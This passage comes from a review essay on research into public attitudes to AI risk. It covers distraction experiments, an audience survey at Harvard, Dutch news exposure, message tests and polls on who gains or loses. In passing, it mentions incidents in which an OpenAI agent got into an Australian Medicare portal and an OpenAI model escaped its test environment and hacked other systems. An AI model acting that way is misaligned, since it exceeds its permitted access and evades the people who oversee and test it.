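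The only change in the other direction is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which the distraction hypothesis predicts. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is too close to the cut-off to dismiss the fall on that basis alone. A better reason for doubt is that the rating rose slightly in Study 3, which had more participants. The p-value for that rise implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so Study 3 is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points but hardly with one of 0.42. However, half of the participants in Study 2 lived in the UK and everyone in Study 3 was American, so there could be an effect only in the UK. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could still be chance, so five alarming headlines seem to distract readers little, if at all.

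Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones. This doesn't show that people consider them equally bad, because nobody can rate extinction a thousand times worse than a biased hiring program on a scale that stops at 10.

### What the experiments leave open

The argument about limited attention is partly about how people rank risks. Suppose someone rates immediate harms at 7 and existential ones at 5, then reads the headlines and raises the second rating to 6. Concern about immediate harms hasn't dropped, but its lead has halved, which might matter to a politician with time for only one bill. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank risks in the first two studies, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings.

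The control group also read nothing, but a newspaper that doesn't run a story about extinction may run one about something else. If an editor with space for one long article on AI runs a piece on rogue superintelligence instead of one on content moderators in Nairobi, readers won't become less worried about the moderators, because they never heard of them. An experiment on readers can't detect this kind of distraction, because it would occur in editors' choices. Finding it would require counting what newspapers stopped covering.

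Legislators and funders could be distracted even if the public isn't. President Biden's executive order on AI is a little evidence against this. He issued it in October 2023, when the argument was at its height, and it covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers as well as catastrophic risks. But a single order can't show what officials would otherwise have worked on. Warnings of extinction do reach politicians. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology entrepreneur on the online forum LessWrong, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

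Reading five headlines once also can't reproduce the effect of three years of films, podcasts and front pages, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure whether the effects lasted. A rating of concern about job losses doesn't show whether the person was thinking of programmers, secretaries or nobody in particular. Extinction stories could make readers less curious about whose jobs are at risk without reducing their worry about job losses.

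The experiments also predate the incidents of 2026, such as the one in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal. Newer polls only partly make up for this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, before the Medicare incident. Of those with jobs, 41% were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. Among respondents, 49% opposed new data centres in their own areas and 21% favoured them. These figures suggest that many people worried about immediate harms after three years of talk about extinction, but they don't show whether people would have worried more without that talk.

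### An evening at Harvard

A talk gives people much more exposure to an argument than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

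About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. These respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven bands, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
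|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The figure most likely to be repeated is that 60% of those with little familiarity became more worried, but that was only nine people. Most of the audience (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times. Kestin and Soares wonder whether the experts could better appreciate the counterarguments, for example that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be easier to align. Only two experts changed their answers, so this explanation is a guess.

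People who attend an event about human extinction are not typical. This audience's average estimate before the talk was already 50.5%, while AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 people who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points, not 6.4.

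Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and Kestin chaired the discussion. The surveys were anonymous, and the two men list most of the weaknesses themselves, including that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Their stake matters more in their interpretation, where they treat the rise in people's confidence as a sign of genuine "belief updates". Newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but an hour with a persuasive speaker for the opposing view might have raised it as much. The study had no comparison group or follow-up survey.

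The study can't test the distraction hypothesis either, because its questions didn't cover immediate harms. A couple of extra questions about jobs or bias would have been enough to test it.

### ChatGPT in the Dutch news

The best evidence on the slow influence of ordinary news comes from the Netherlands. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) asked whether newspapers had caused a panic over ChatGPT. They collected 2,056 articles from January to October 2023 and surveyed the same people repeatedly during those months. For each person, they multiplied how often that person used each news outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles the outlet had run in the four weeks before the survey, then weighted the result by the articles' tone.

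News exposure helped people find out that ChatGPT existed. Among otherwise average people who hadn't yet heard of it, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above the mean) would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). But exposure to positive or negative coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, and exposure to stronger language about it didn't affect how big a change they expected.

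The tone of the coverage stayed roughly level, and negative sentences became slightly less common. The public came to expect a slightly smaller and slightly better effect on society.

This fits agenda-setting quite well, since the news seems to have influenced what people noticed but not what they thought of it. The method would miss weak effects, though. People reported their own reading habits only once, at the start, and someone who reads a newspaper every day may skip every article about technology. Also, if most outlets are similarly neutral, their readers see coverage too similar for a difference in opinion to appear. The study covers one product in its first year, so it can't show how people respond to a lawsuit over a child's death or a month of stories about AI agents breaking into computers.

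*Method, Mind, and Morality* offers a possible reason why people don't simply absorb the coverage they see: they use frames to cope with more information than they can handle. The researchers interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. The professionals struggled to keep up with the news, talk about AI with colleagues and family, decide who is responsible for its effects on society, and weigh competing goals. The researchers sort the public argument into three debates: how people make AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how to use it, particularly whether to slow down or speed up.

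The professionals interviewed build AI and still find it hard to say who is responsible when it causes harm, so newspaper readers are unlikely to find it easier. The debate over speed also doesn't obviously address who would be harmed, since a fast or a slow transition could hurt the same clerks. But interviews with professionals can't show what the public believes or whether any article changed someone's mind.

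### Which harms make people want to act?

Worry doesn't always lead to action, and several campaign groups have tested which messages might prompt it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to get them to act, for example by contacting a representative or signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

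Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about weapons did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

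A test like this measures which message people prefer, not how many people each message persuades. Suppose 100 people would all sign a petition after reading either a message about jobs or one about extinction, and 90 of them find the jobs message more compelling. The jobs message would win the test easily, but using it instead of the other wouldn't add any signatures. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also greatly lower a theme's average. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did this to the mental health theme. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often.

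The Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations were behind the test. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act. The poor result for extinction is a little more credible because it runs against their own experience. They attribute it to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and difficulty in caring about dangers unlike anything they have known.

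In March 2026, a randomised trial in Britain by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, produced a different ranking. It measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports index scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for jobs, 38 for relationships and 14 for extinction. Since the top harm scored exactly 100, the index is probably relative, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

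Extinction came last in both countries, but the order of the other themes depended on which ones the researchers had included. The American test had no environmental theme, and the post says the British one did not cover children and AI companions. Other studies have the same limitation. Clearer Thinking asked 403 people about 16 concerns in October 2025, including the suffering of AI systems themselves, but left out the environment, the effects of data centres on their neighbours and children's access to inappropriate content. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which involved 8,255 people in the United States, tested frames that researchers had devised and then refined with experts and partner organisations. That is sensible, but the tests can't show how people would respond to a frame about a group that no researcher, expert or partner thought of.

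The post supports its case by comparing turnout at a protest with signatures on a petition, which is a poor comparison because signing a petition takes much less time than marching in London. About 300 people joined what the post calls the biggest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, while a small-town petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures.

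Fairness and company power may need separating too. Inequality did badly in the American test, yet *UK Compass*, a study of British voters, describes "reining in billionaire tech power" as the only frame it tested that appealed to both Green voters on the left and Reform voters on the populist right. Most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. These results don't contradict each other, because the American test compared inequality with jobs and children, not with a defence of business. A message about billionaires also identifies who gains and gives people someone to be angry with, which the word "inequality" does not.

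In the most recent and least formal test, conducted in July and August 2026, researchers had conservative and liberal men and women rate messages by turning a dial as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a sequence that worked with all four groups. It starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then moves to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and ends with catastrophe. *The AI Doc* uses nearly the opposite order, with extinction in the first half hour. Focus groups are too small to show how the public would respond, but the recommended sequence presents current harms and catastrophe as parts of one story, whereas the distraction hypothesis treats them as competing for attention.

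### Does it help to name a victim?

None of these tests isolates the effect of naming a harmed group. Messages about children and messages about extinction differ in who is harmed, but also in how soon, how severe and how believable the harm is. In Social Change Lab's trial, over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The post gives that figure only for the whole study, so it doesn't show whether messages about any particular victim produced more signatures.

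The most suggestive evidence comes from internet searches. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the international summit at Bletchley Park. They rose in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, and the lawsuit that followed. The death of one named teenager seems to have led more people to look up regulation than warnings about all of humanity did. But the lawsuit was itself news about regulation, and people who search for something don't necessarily support it.

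The post offers a possible explanation, which is that stories need "a hero, a victim, someone to rescue" and extinction leaves nobody to rescue. It credits this idea to Trippenbach and colleagues, but their third reason was that people have no personal experience to relate the danger to. The theory may still be right. According to the post, anger was the only emotion in the British trial that predicted action, and it is easier to be angry on behalf of a particular person.

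A test would be simple to design. One group would read that people may lose their jobs to AI, and another would read the same text about secretaries over 55. Both would then be asked to sign the same petition. If a quarter of the first group signed, the researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% in the second. Message tests are often too small for this. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request from Social Change Lab, proposed a trial with about 1,600 participants and eight conditions, or at most 200 people in each. With 200, a test would reliably detect only a rise from 25% to about 38% or more. The British trial was more than twice as large as planned, but it would still have needed many more people in each condition to reliably detect a five-point difference.

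Trippenbach and colleagues want to use everyday concerns to build demand for measures against AI's risks in general, including catastrophic ones, but people with those concerns may not support all of these measures. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and children supports rules on chatbots but may not care about limits on training larger models. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the overlap between the two kinds of rules is their post's "least proven claim". If the overlap is small, campaigners will have used children and workers to attract attention to a law that does little for either group.

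### Whom do people expect to gain and lose?

Surveys often ask about AI's gains for everyone at once, as company leaders do when they write about them. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that only 31% were confident AI would benefit humanity. Someone who expects gains for the rich and losses for everybody else would have trouble answering that question.

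Optimism about AI was concentrated among men and better-off people, while women and people on lower incomes were more worried. Trippenbach and colleagues think this difference comes from trust, since people for whom the system works tend to trust institutions and see AI as part of the system. A simpler explanation is that richer people expect to gain more from AI, perhaps because they own shares or have jobs that it speeds up. Both explanations could be true. More respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind (42%) than thought they did (33%).

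People seem to worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Trippenbach and colleagues found that 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, while 41% of employed people in the Annenberg survey feared for their own job or hours. The questions and dates differ, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction makes sense because a person can expect large job losses and still think that others will bear most of them.

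Annenberg's figures also differ by party. Half of employed Democrats were worried about their own work, compared with 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans. Differences in occupation might explain some of the 18-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, but probably not all of it. People's answers about their own prospects probably also reflect what they think of AI, the economy or the government.

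Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that attitudes to regulation were much less political. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support for regulating AI was high in every country and didn't vary with political ideology or occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg infer that worry about losing work to AI is widespread across occupations. They may be right, but people support regulation for many reasons, including worry about deepfakes, so similar support across occupations doesn't by itself show a shared worry about losing work.

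Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of imaginary regulations that varied in three respects: whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation aimed at safety. This preference was stronger among those who expected AI to affect them personally and weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. The weaker preference fits the earlier example of two people facing the same danger, where the one with more to gain accepts more risk. But the survey did not ask how much people expected to gain, so other explanations are possible. For AI at work, people had no clear preference between government and company control, so those who want governments to protect workers from AI still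 need to persuade others, including people who want AI regulated.

The optimists' message that AI will benefit "our children and our future" seems to win over about as many people as it puts off. *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports how American voters reacted to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created and that developing it is a moral obligation. Some 32% agreed, 31% disagreed and more than a third did neither.

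It is harder to say whether concern about losing control of AI is growing or shrinking. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has held steady at around 60% in various polls, but according to the LessWrong post, it fell from 67% to 36% in two years in Seismic's survey. Both appear to rely on the same survey, so either they are describing different questions or one of them is wrong.

### Advice for people who explain AI

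Scholars were giving advice about AI stories well before most of the evidence on their effects existed. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about which stories dominated and which were missing. The experts complained of two extremes, killer robots and miracle cures. They thought tales of superintelligence distracted the public, and they wanted more stories about ordinary uses, told by and about a wider range of people.

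Some of that advice has aged badly. Several of the experts treated human-level AI as a subject for science fiction, and one called the threat to jobs "absolute nonsense". A writer who followed their advice would have left readers unprepared for the past three years. The experts also had not tested their belief that superintelligence distracts people, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give it little support.

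Their point about who appears in the stories has lasted better. One interviewee said that asking what "we" want from AI is less useful than asking "who do we include in that 'we'". The developers of a self-driving car want it, but the people whose streets it will use had no part in the decision.

*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) contains more recent guidance for language technology researchers who talk to journalists. Wilson advises them to explain words such as "reason" and "understand", to avoid raising expectations they can't meet, and to be frank about ethical failures. They should be ready to explain what someone should have done differently, or why nobody should have attempted the project at all. Such explanations include the human decisions that a phrase like "the algorithm discriminated" leaves out. Wilson doesn't suggest that researchers also say who would gain or lose from their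 work. An interviewer could ask them about that, which is a fairer question for a scientist than whether humanity will survive.

Even members of the same household may disagree about whether AI would be good for people like them, so the answer needs some detail. In Chubb and colleagues' interviews, one participant had very poor eyesight, would never be able to drive and was eagerly waiting for self-driving cars. The participant's partner hated the idea and distrusted computers.
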